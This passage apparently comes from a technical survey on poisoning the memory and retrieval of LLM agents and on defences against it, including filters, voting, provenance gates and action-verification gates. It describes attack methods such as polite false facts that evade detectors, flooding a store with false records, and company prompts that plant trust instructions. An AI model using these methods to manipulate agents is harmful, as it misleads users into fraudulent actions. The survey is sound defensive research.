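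The comparison between systems is approximate because each used its own search settings, and some gave the agent more text than others. The language model that checked memories for planted content also counted fragments as planted content, so some of the "retrieved" content may have been too incomplete to act on.

Deleting the original planted memory may not end an attack, because when an agent acts on planted content, the record of that task can also contain the planted instruction. In about 40% of the tasks in which A-MEM retrieved planted content, at least some of it came from these later copies, and in 8% all of it did.

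### The effect of a long, harmless history

Agents in real use often already have a lot in memory when an attack begins. Yang and colleagues simulated this with 31 longer trajectories that mix all four environments. They ran each one with an empty memory and again after loading about 48 ordinary conversations (roughly 500 messages).

| Memory system | Retrieved, empty memory | Retrieved, long history | Acted on, empty memory | Acted on, long history |
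|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% |

The history had little effect on whether the systems stored the planted content, but they retrieved it less often because harmless memories took up some of the few places in the results. When A-MEM did retrieve the content, the agent acted on it roughly 12% of the time, about as often as before.

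Letta's results changed the most. With an empty memory, it was the worst affected of the five, and the attack's success rate stayed around 15% even more than 30 tasks later. After a long history, the attack never succeeded. Text in Letta's core memory appears in every prompt without a search, and Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to the core, which would explain the difference.

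Planted content can affect many users even if the agent acts on it in few tasks. With Memora and a long history, the agent acted on planted content in 5.32% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.16% of runs.

Memory systems that return more of the original text may also be more useful. After each run with a long history, the researchers asked a question about the earlier conversations. The two systems that retrieved the most planted content also had the best recall, with A-MEM answering 76.9% correctly and Memora 75.0%. Graphiti answered 70.2% correctly, Letta 65.2% and Mem0 64.4%. There were only 31 different questions, so the smaller gaps mean little.

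### How untrusted text becomes a memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, or ways in which an agent comes to save something:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember it.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and it judges that the text qualifies.
- The agent summarises its history when its context fills up or a session ends, and the text ends up in the summary.
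- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill that includes a planted step.

Only the first channel needs a command. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so an attacker can succeed with text that merely looks important or useful. The fourth may be the most serious, because an agent follows a skill step by step. If the agent also revises its skills after each use, it may treat the planted step as proven because nothing went wrong.

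The researchers built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, called MPBench, and ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often the agent saved the planted content, and how often the saved content influenced a related request in a later session. The final column multiplies these two rates.

| Agent and planted content | Saved | Influenced a later session, if saved | Both |
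|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, command to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% |
| OpenClaw, plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% |
| Hermes, command to remember | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Hermes, plausible false fact | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |

Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw. It also puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to call a search tool. These features help an agent on long tasks but also make it easier to poison.

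False facts were less effective than commands overall, but they were harder to detect. Dash and colleagues tested four defences designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command or heavy repetition, but only 42.5% of those without them. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. Retraining or adapting three of the defences for memory poisoning did not close this gap without making them worse in other ways. One then detected both kinds of attack at almost the same rate, but it still missed more than half of each.

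These tests used only one model. In the email, Slack and web tasks, the planted text was also labeled as untrusted external data, and many real agents don't add such a label. The rates could be higher or lower for other models and agents.

Other evidence also suggests that a model can resist injections and still be vulnerable through its memory. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out a task that an attacker had injected alongside the user's own, but memory poisoning succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases. This may be because a false record of the user's preferences is more persuasive than an instruction from a stranger. However, the two tests are not directly comparable, because in the second the planted memories served to justify a request the agent would normally refuse.

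### Attempts by real companies

Microsoft (2026) reports that companies have tried to poison AI assistants' memories. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, intended to change what an assistant remembered.

Most of these attempts used a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, it has the user's authority under the instruction hierarchy, though the user may see only a helpful summary.

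The companies were all real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Software for adding such buttons is freely available, and its makers market it as a way to appear more often in AI answers. Some of the sites also have comment sections, so an assistant that treats the site as reliable might treat strangers' comments there as reliable too.

Microsoft shows that companies are making these attempts, but does not report how often they change a recommendation. Its account of an executive who signs a large contract on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

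### How well recent models resist

Developers now publish some measurements of how well their models resist prompt injection. OpenAI updated its results for the GPT-5.6 family in August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks written by an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which are placed in material such as emails, web pages and files, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

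Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, also describe progress. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also found that resistance to injection was the area of agent safety that improved most from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, with gains in coding, computer use and browsing.

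Attack success rates can differ greatly between settings. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026, none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker who can send many emails is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who can send only one.

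Success rates also depend on the type of attack. In OpenAI's tests, 2.94% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna. When Yang and colleagues tested the same model in MemoryDojo, it carried out the attacker's goal in 21% to 25% of the tasks in which it first read the untuned text. With A-MEM, it did so again in 21% of the tasks that followed. The two tests used different attacks and tools, so their results don't contradict each other, but a low attack success rate in a developer's own tests doesn't guarantee similar resistance once an agent has a memory.

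## Filtering retrieved text before the planner reads it

A filter checks each item the search returns and removes those that fail its check before the planner reads them. Some filters compare an item with the agent's current state, as RPMS does when it checks what the agent is holding. Others check whether the item is relevant, whether it comes from a trusted source and applies to this case, whether other sources agree with it, or whether it contains instructions.

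Each kind of filter misses some misleading content. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice, and the search returns these invented items:

| Item | Relevance filter | Source and scope filter | Agreement filter | Instruction filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's brochure | Removes it | Keeps it | Ignores it | Keeps it |
| A payment procedure that the company replaced last year | Keeps it | Removes it if the record shows the replacement | Keeps it if other old documents repeat it | May remove it, since a procedure consists of instructions |
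| An outsider's email ordering all payments to a new account | Keeps it | Removes it | Removes it if other records show the old account | Removes it |
| An outsider's email falsely stating that the supplier has changed banks | Keeps it | Removes it | Removes it if other records show the old account | Keeps it |

If the supplier really had changed banks, its honest email might look just like the last item, and the same filters would remove it.

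### Relevance

A relevance grader scores how well each retrieved item helps with the query. Corrective RAG (2024) used a small trained model for this. If at least one passage scored above an upper threshold, the system kept the results and cut out the irrelevant parts. If every passage scored below a lower threshold, it discarded them all and searched the web. Otherwise, it used both the retrieved results and a web search. Searching the web helps when the store lacks the answer, but the web may contain worse text than the store.

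Later systems filter retrieved text with a language model, which can also extract the useful part of a passage. D²Plan's Purifier works this way and modestly improves accuracy.

A relevance grader cannot detect that an on-topic item is false or outdated. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against planted documents, including a relevance reranker. The reranker gave little protection against planted text that closely matched the question, because it kept that text near the top.

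### Source and scope

A metadata gate filters retrieved items by facts about them, such as who wrote them, when, which project they cover and whether a newer item has replaced them. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) describes a detailed gate for coding agents. The benchmark has 60 series of three coding sessions. The earlier sessions reveal something the agent will need, such as a reviewer's rule about an export format, and the last tests whether the agent applies it.

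For a task $q$ and a memory $m$, the gate $G(q,m)$ is 0 if the memory fails any of these checks, and 1 otherwise:

- It is active, so nobody has deleted it, replaced it or marked it for review.
- It covers the current repository, files and code symbols.
- Its period of validity has not ended.
- Its risk and staleness scores are below set limits.
- It has a record of the evidence behind it, if the system requires one.
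- It is a type of memory that the system allows for this task.

A memory that fails gets a score of $-\infty$, so the agent never sees it. The system ranks the rest by

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{score}(q,m) ={}& w_{\text{sem}}\cos(e_q,e_m) + w_{\text{tag}}J + w_{\text{file}}F + w_{\text{sym}}Y + w_{\text{task}}K \\
&+ w_{\text{type}}\pi + w_{\text{conf}}c + w_{\text{util}}u + w_{\text{verify}}v + w_{\text{prov}}p \\
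&- \lambda_{\text{stale}}s - \lambda_{\text{risk}}r - \lambda_{\text{age}}\log(1+\Delta t) - \lambda_{\text{overscope}}o.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line measures how well the memory matches the task, using embedding similarity and shared tags ($J$), files ($F$), code symbols ($Y$) and task type ($K$). The second line rewards a preferred memory type ($\pi$), confidence ($c$), usefulness ($u$), human verification ($v$) and strong provenance ($p$). The third subtracts penalties for staleness ($s$), risk ($r$), age ($\Delta t$) and advice that goes beyond its scope ($o$). Each $w$ and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.

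In this invented example, the agent has to add a date to a billing export. Similarity has a weight of 1, file match and staleness each have a weight of 0.5, and the other weights are zero.

| Memory | Similarity | File match | Staleness | Gate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Billing exports use DD/MM/YYYY" (since replaced) | 0.92 | 1 | 0.5 | Fails | $-\infty$ |
| "Billing exports use YYYY-MM-DD" | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | Passes | 1.38 |
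| "An export test failed once, cause unknown" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6 | Passes | 0.50 |

Ranking by similarity alone would put the replaced rule first.

How much the gate helps in practice is unclear. Singh planned a comparison with similarity-only retrieval but did not run it, and also did not run the versions that ignored scope or periods of validity. The closest test removed the gate but kept the scoring formula. Singh ran each condition three times on every series, using GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI:

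| Memory system | Final sessions passed, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 21 |
| Scoring formula without the gate | 72 |
| Scoring formula with the gate | 80 |
| Each recorded event stored word for word | 89 |

The gate's advantage of eight sessions could easily be chance, and a much simpler store did at least as well. The benchmark also recorded no harmful memories in any condition, so it could not show whether the gate blocks them.

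Other systems use different metadata. MemGuard reuses the scores from its admission test. Wang and colleagues found that MemGuard beat ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system, by 5.3 to 7.9 points on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and by 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and software tasks. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks leave traces in metadata even when the content looks normal. Forty records saved by three accounts within an hour would look suspicious even if each one seemed harmless.

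Labeling stored text can also help. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* (2026) describes a test by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored text came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The foundation calls this a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary". It recommends recording the author, the date and the files that existed at the time, and setting the risk level by how the agent will use the text.

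A provenance gate cannot catch a trusted colleague's mistake or a false record from a stolen account. It also fails if the agent summarises an outsider's email and saves the summary as its own note, because the note no longer shows that the content came from the outsider. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) proposes a defence called SENTINEL, which uses taint analysis, a computer security technique that marks untrusted input and tracks where it spreads.

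### Voting between passages

An agreement filter compares several retrieved items with one another. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG. In its basic form, the model answers the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of the answers. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG returns the answer with the most votes.

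Suppose the model reads ten passages separately. Seven support answer A, one supports B, and the model abstains on the other two. If an attacker replaces two of the A passages with ones that support B, A still wins the vote 5 to 3, but replacing three produces a 4 to 4 tie.

The general rule counts only the votes from passages the attacker did not touch. If the attacker controls $k'$ passages, A is certain to win when

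$$n_A - n_B > k',$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the untouched votes for A and for its closest rival. With two A passages replaced, the untouched votes are 5 and 1, and their difference of 4 is greater than 2. With three replaced, the untouched votes are 4 and 1, and their difference of 3 is not greater than 3. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

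Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore counts the keywords in each answer, drops the rare ones, and asks the model to answer from those that remain. If $n$ passages give an answer, a keyword must appear in at least $\min(0.2n, 3)$ of those answers. In the 5 to 3 vote, eight passages gave an answer, so the threshold is 1.6. Both A and B pass it, and the model still has to choose between them. To guarantee a correct answer, Xiang and colleagues check every set of keywords that an attacker could produce.

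They tested this version with Mistral-7B on 100 short-answer questions about the news, using ten passages for each. Without an attack, accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. When one passage contained a planted false fact, the model gave the attacker's answer 15% of the time, compared with 80% without the defence. For 38% of the questions, they could guarantee a correct answer whatever that one passage contained. They could not guarantee any correct answers when half the passages were corrupt.

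RobustRAG did worse in another team's tests. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran it with Mistral-Nemo and no attack. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 54%, compared with 78% for ordinary retrieval. On Natural Questions, which Xiang and colleagues treat as answerable from single passages, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 69%. The loss was twice as large on HotpotQA, where the model had to combine passages.

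### Why voting suits answers better than plans

Voting works best when several passages each contain the whole answer, but a plan often combines facts that each appear in only one document. For example, an agent issuing a refund might need the deadline from the company policy, the name of the form from a manual, and the approver for large amounts from a memo. No single document supports the whole plan, so a model that reads them separately produces only parts of it.

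Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and voting on each. This would let an agent combine documents, but it doesn't protect a step that rests on a single source. Suppose an agent is planning a refund, and six passages support the deadline, four support the form and only one memo supports the approval rule. One false passage about approvals would tie the vote on that step, and replacing the memo with a false passage would win it. The agent could then send a refund without approval.

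Two correct plans can also conflict. If some records heat food in a microwave and others use a pan on the stove, separate votes on each step could produce a plan that fetches the pan and then puts it in the microwave. An agent could avoid this by voting on whole plans, but then fewer records would agree exactly.

Voting also favours old information. After a supplier changes banks, a store may contain seven invoices with the old account and one notice with the new one. Voting would then select the old account, even without an attack on the system.

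### Checking passages against the model's knowledge

TrustRAG, Zhou and colleagues' defence, first looks for suspiciously similar passages, because texts written to promote the same false answer often have similar embeddings. It splits the retrieved passages into two groups by embedding and removes a group whose members are unusually close together. It also checks how many words the passages share, so that it doesn't discard a genuine passage grouped with a planted one.

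The model then writes down information about the question from its training. It compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that are irrelevant or seem malicious, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, TrustRAG cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 9% when a fifth of the retrieved passages were planted. When all were planted, the rate fell from 98% to 2%, and the model still answered 83% of questions correctly. With no genuine passages, it must have relied mainly on its own knowledge.

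Planning agents often retrieve text because they lack the relevant knowledge. Jung and colleagues ran TrustRAG with the same model on NeoQA, a benchmark about fictional events that the model could not have seen in training. Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. A company's internal procedures are more like NeoQA's events than like general knowledge, so an agent that looks them up could suffer a similar drop in accuracy.

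### Comparing what memories lead the agent to do

A memory can look harmless on its own and still cause harm in a particular task. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which sounds sensible but would also prioritise a phishing email that looks urgent. The paper's filter therefore judges each memory by the reasoning it leads to.

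The agent retrieves four memories by default. For each one, the model explains how it bears on the current request, then reduces the explanation to a chain of things and relationships. The filter scores how much each chain differs from the others and removes any memory whose score exceeds a threshold. It saves the rejected chains as lessons, and the agent compares its final plan with them before acting.

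The table shows one of the tests, an AgentPoison attack on EHRAgent with GPT-4o mini. The attack counts as successful if it changes the outcome of the whole task.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.0% |
| A model that audits each memory | 100% | 70.2% |
| A trained classifier | 100% | 19.1% |
| A filter for unnatural text | 100% | 66.0% |
| A-MemGuard | 36.2% | 71.3% |

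Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. In this test, the attack's success rate at retrieval did fall that much, from 100% to 2.1%, but the attack still changed the outcome of more than a third of the tasks. The filter also lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly 12 points. The percentages suggest that the test had only about 47 questions, so that drop is five or six answers. In the three other EHRAgent configurations, ordinary accuracy changed by between −9.7 and +1.3 points.

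Retrieving more memories made the consensus stronger. In one configuration with a small Llama model, attack success was 42% with two memories and 4% with eight. But this works only if most of the retrieved memories are sound, which Wei and colleagues assume. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent false records, because these become the consensus. An honest mistake could have the same effect if the agent has stored it many times.

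### Detecting instructions

An injection detector removes all or part of an item if it finds text meant to direct the agent. The clearest evidence about memory comes from Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They wrote 16 attacks on personal assistants, delivered by email or calendar invitation. Each attack had one version with firm instructions and another with polite requests or false facts.

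DataFilter, a Llama model trained to detect injections, found none of the attacks. PromptArmor, which asks a general-purpose model to look for injections, found 85% of the attacks when they were worded firmly but only 6% when they were worded politely. Torres and colleagues observed that the model tended to react to authoritative language. Dash and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap on MPBench.

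These detectors are also harder to use in planning, because the agent retrieves manuals, action rules and skills in order to follow their instructions. A filter that removed every instruction would remove these procedures along with the attacks. The filter has to determine whether a source is allowed to give a particular instruction, which requires the text's provenance as well as its content.

### Combining the checks

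Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, combines several of these checks. It filters new information before the agent saves it, and can filter again when the agent retrieves it. (Other admission tests check the agent's own lessons for mistakes.) A developer chooses one of three saving policies. The loosest asks a model only whether the information will be useful. The middle policy has a model score four properties from 0 to 1, then calculates

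$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o).$$

Usefulness $U$ depends on how much the information will help with future tasks ($u$) and how reliable it seems ($r$). Vulnerability $V$ depends on the type of content ($t$) and how trustworthy its origin is ($o$). The value of $t$ is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact, while $o$ is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The system saves the information only if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$.

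The formula blocks commands better than it blocks false facts. An instruction from an untrusted email has $V = 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, so the system rejects it. If the same email introduces a new colleague and gives an address, the content counts as contact details and $V = 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. With middling scores of 0.5 for both $u$ and $r$, $U$ is also 0.5, and the system saves the address. If the agent later copies this "colleague" on confidential emails, the false fact has the same effect as a command to do so.

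The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist that covers potential harm, sensitive information, the source, contradictions, instructions, whether anyone can verify the claim, and its future use. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. At retrieval, an optional screen removes memories that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources, or contain instructions that don't come from a trusted source.

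Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry with five memory systems and four models, and reported mainly on the polite attacks. With no defence, the agents saved about 98% of the planted content, and the attacks changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. The middle policy still admitted at least 70% of the planted content with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest policy admitted an average of 15% across those two models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which applied the checklist poorly. Adding the retrieval screen to the strictest policy cut the attacks' overall success rate to below 12% with the three stronger models and about 20% with Llama.

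To measure how the defences affected ordinary work, the researchers gave each agent 32 emails and calendar events from a simulated working week, then tested its recall and tool use. With the memory system A-Mem, using the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered the word overlap with correct answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers were sometimes better under the middle policy than with no defence. Performance fell further in some other combinations. ExpeL's performance declined as the policies became stricter, and Llama rejected many legitimate messages even under the loosest policy.

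Torres and colleagues did not count how many useful memories each policy rejected, and an average score can hide the loss of one important message, such as a change to a deadline. The attackers in these tests also did not know about AM-Sentry, and defences tested only against fixed attacks look stronger than they are.

### The cost of wrongly rejected items

Whether a filter is worth using depends on how often it removes good items as well as bad ones. Let $p$ be the share of retrieved items that are misleading, $d$ the chance that the filter removes a misleading item, and $f$ the chance that it removes a useful one. If a misleading item does harm $H$ and a useful one brings a benefit $B$, the filter helps on average when

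$$p\,d\,H > (1-p)\,f\,B.$$

PromptArmor detects 84.4% of recognisable attacks on MPBench and has a 1% false alarm rate. As a rough illustration, if five of every 1,000 retrieved items were such attacks and the rest were useful, it would remove about four attacks and ten useful items. Filtering is then worthwhile if an attack does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a useful item does good. A bad tip about where to find a potato may not do that much harm, but a fraudulent bank transfer easily does.

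Wrong rejections compound over a plan just as wrong steps do, because each step may need its own record. If a plan relies on ten records and the filter has a 5% chance of wrongly removing each one, all ten survive only about 60% of the time. At a 1% chance, that rises to about 90%. MemShield is therefore designed to guarantee a limit on wrong rejections that still holds if a developer changes the agent's language model.

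In DreamBench-SWE, Singh's stricter retrieval settings cut the number of sessions passed from 80 to 42 out of 180. They required a higher score, admitted at most three memories and limited their total length to 600 tokens. The experiment changed all three settings at once, so it doesn't show which caused the drop. Losing a memory also does unusual harm in this benchmark, because the hidden rules are arbitrary and an agent can't work them out any other way. But many real procedures are arbitrary too, such as which form a company uses for refunds.

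A system can make filtering mistakes easier to correct. DreamBench-SWE's memory system blocks doubtful memories from retrieval but keeps the original records, so a developer can restore any that the filter wrongly rejected. A filter can also alert the planner when it has removed everything relevant to a step. The planner can then search again or ask the user instead of inventing the missing step.

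## Checking a proposed action before it is carried out

A filter assesses retrieved text before the planner has decided how to use it. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example where that is too early. A user supplied a shipping address sixty days ago, no other record contradicts it, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked for a parcel of printed documents, but it should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The memory is identical in both cases, so no score based on it alone can separate them, but a gate on the action can because it also accounts for how much harm a mistake would do.

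### From an action to its premises

Wang and colleagues built such a gate, called AMV-Guard (for action-conditioned memory verification). It examines only actions that change something, such as sending a message. It first lists the action's premises, the conditions that must hold for the action to be safe and correct. If the action is sending a text message, the stored phone number must be right and the phone must have cellular service. A memory about the Wi-Fi settings may be relevant to the same task, but an error in it would not affect the message.

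A language model proposes premises from the action, the plan so far and the retrieved memories. Separate rules add any premises that the tool's published description requires. A filter learned from training cases then removes premises that have repeatedly proved irrelevant to that kind of action.

AMV-Guard next estimates the chance that each supporting memory is wrong, using a statistical model trained on features such as the memory's age, how trustworthy its source is, how many records support or contradict it, and the language model's own confidence. That confidence is a poor guide by itself. On average, it differed from the true error rate by 0.319 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.082 for the trained estimates. The gate let through a harmful action in 65.8% of test cases when it relied on raw confidence, and in none when it used the trained estimates.

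The gate can then allow the action, reject it, or verify a premise. If a check shows that the premise is almost certainly false, the gate returns the evidence to the agent, which can propose a different action.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the stored address has a 0.2 chance of being wrong. The agent can check it at a loss of 1, and the check is right 90% of the time. Declining to ship carries a loss of 10, and shipping to a wrong address carries a loss of $\theta$, all in the same units.

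The check confirms the address in two situations: the address is right and the check is right, or both are wrong. The chance of a confirmation is therefore

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The chance of a refutation is the remaining 0.26. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the address is wrong after each result:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confirmed}) = \frac{0.02}{0.74} \approx 0.027, \qquad P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{refuted}) = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.692.$$

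Proceeding without a check has an expected cost of $0.2\theta$, and declining costs 10. If the agent checks first, then ships after a confirmation and declines after a refutation, the expected cost is

$$1 + 0.74 \times 0.027\,\theta + 0.26 \times 10 = 3.6 + 0.02\,\theta.$$

Checking and proceeding have the same expected loss when $0.2\theta = 3.6 + 0.02\theta$, which gives $\theta = 20$. Checking and declining have the same expected loss when $3.6 + 0.02\theta = 10$, which gives $\theta = 320$. The agent should therefore proceed if the loss from an error is below 20, check if it is between 20 and 320, and decline if it is above 320. The next table gives one example from each range, assuming the agent makes the best choice after any check.

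| Cost of an error | Proceed | Verify | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Proceed |
| 100 | 20 | 5.6 | 10 | Verify |
| 500 | 100 | 11 | 10 | Decline |

If an error cost 5, the agent would ship even after a refutation, because the expected loss would be only about 3.5. If an error cost 500, it would decline even after a confirmation, because the remaining 2.7% risk has an expected cost of about 13.5. In both cases the check would cost 1 without changing the decision. A perfect check would remove the upper limit, because the agent would never ship to a wrong address after checking. Verifying would then cost 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, however serious an error might be.

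A check has value only if it can change what the agent does, so AMV-Guard compares the expected loss of the best decision now with that of the best decision after the check. At $\theta = 100$, the best decision without a check is to decline, with a loss of 10, so the check reduces the expected loss by 10 − 5.6 = 4.4. A system that scored each check by how much it reduced the expected loss of a fixed action would never check anything, because checking leaves the average risk of the planned shipment unchanged at 0.74 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.692 ≈ 0.2.

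When several checks are available, AMV-Guard runs the one with the greatest estimated benefit, updates its estimates and recalculates. It can also look two checks ahead. For example, a parcel may need both a correct address and someone at home to sign for it. If confirming only one leaves too much risk to ship, each check looks worthless by itself, even though the two together might justify shipping. On development data, looking two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions that the agent carried out from 17% to 100%.

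### Results on ToolSandbox

Wang and colleagues tested the gate on ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with contacts, messages and settings. In most cases, they changed some of the facts after the agent had stored what it knew, so its memories could be stale. They ran 640 test cases three times with the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The static version in the table has the same information as AMV-Guard but chooses its checks in advance.

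| Method | Harmful first proposals carried out | Average cost of checks | Cases with an approved action | Raw harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.75% | 68.23% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 28.02% | 74.58% |
| Static version | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 6.82% | 72.34% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 7.03% | 73.91% |

AMV-Guard used about a third fewer resources on checks than the static version. The method that checks everything was less safe than either because it doesn't weigh the risk that remains after its checks.

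The first proposal was safe in only 200 of the 600 cases in each run, so the gate should have stopped most first proposals. It approved all 200 safe ones and approved an action in another 65 cases after the agent replanned, for an overall approval rate of 44.17%. In 191 cases the agent finished without an approved action, and in 144 the gate declined.

The 0% counts only harmful original proposals that the agent carried out before any replanning, while the 7.03% raw harm rate counts every harmful action in all 640 cases. The 0% also excludes 40 cases per run in which the agent had chosen the wrong action or misunderstood the request, because checking memories cannot fix those errors. A rate of 7.03% is 45 cases, so even if all 40 excluded cases ended in harm, at least five of the other 600 did too. The harm in those cases must have come from a later action, such as one the agent proposed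 after replanning, which the 0% does not count.

The savings sometimes came with worse results. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard cut the cost of checks by 58.9% compared with the static version, but task completion fell from 74.79% to 70.16% and raw harm rose from 14.27% to 15.78%.

The results also depend on how large a loss someone assigns to errors. In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the action and memories the same and changed only the size of the loss. The gate ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It let through no harmful actions in the high-loss cases but did so in 64.2% of the medium-loss cases. A team that underestimates a loss could therefore end up with a gate that routinely allows actions that cause it.

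### Unfamiliar tools and the AppWorld test

AMV-Guard cannot check a premise it does not list, so missing even a few premises can let harmful actions through. With familiar tools, it found every critical premise and let through no harmful actions. When the tools came from unfamiliar domains, it found 92.5% of critical premises, and harmful actions got through in 15.2% of cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested the gate on AppWorld. They ran 100 tasks twice, once with accurate memories and once with stale ones. This test used only the decision method and treated everything an action relied on as one premise with one available check.

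| Method | Harmful first proposals carried out | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 18.95% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Static version | 8.42% | 2.655 | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 7.89% | 2.090 | 28.0% |

The gate prevented more than half of the harmful first proposals, but it also blocked about 30% of the safe ones. The agent completed 15 fewer of its 200 runs than without a gate. AMV-Guard and the static version differed by only one case of harm.

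### Testing whether each step is possible

Some mistakes can be identified with certainty from the plan itself, even though a premise may be uncertain. For example, an agent can't heat a potato it isn't holding. EmbodiExp checks stored advice for such requirements, and a plan validator checks the agent's own actions. The validator needs a description of each action's preconditions and effects, which correspond to the requirements and results in an EmbodiExp entry.

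The validator starts from the initial state, checks the preconditions of the first action, applies its effects, and moves on to the next. A plan is valid if every action passes and the final state meets the goal. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), PDDL, the standard input for automated planners, is the most widely used language for describing these states, actions and goals, and the program VAL can check plans written for it.

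In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) used VAL to find why plans fail. Under each of six prompting methods, 46% to 64% of plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. Agents that acted step by step could query the current state, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second call to the same model as a critic barely changed how often an impossible action ended the task (66% of attempts, against 67% without it). The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not check the state. The tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, which are now old, and newer reasoning models may make fewer such errors.

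*RAG-Modulo* (Jain, Jermaine and Unhelkar, 2024), an early system that combined such checks with retrieval, had three critics examine each action. The first checked whether the command was correctly written, the second whether it made sense in the current situation (for example, whether the robot had the right key for a door), and the third whether the robot could physically complete it. When a task succeeded, the system stored its feasible steps, each with the previous action and the critics' verdict on that action, so a stored step could show how to recover from a rejected action.

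On 100 difficult tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, GPT-4o succeeded on 57% with this memory and 37% with the critics alone. On a simpler set, the gap was smaller, at 48% against 43%. The last critic tested an action by running it until it finished or hit an obstacle, which is fine for a robot crossing a simulated room but cannot protect against an irreversible payment.

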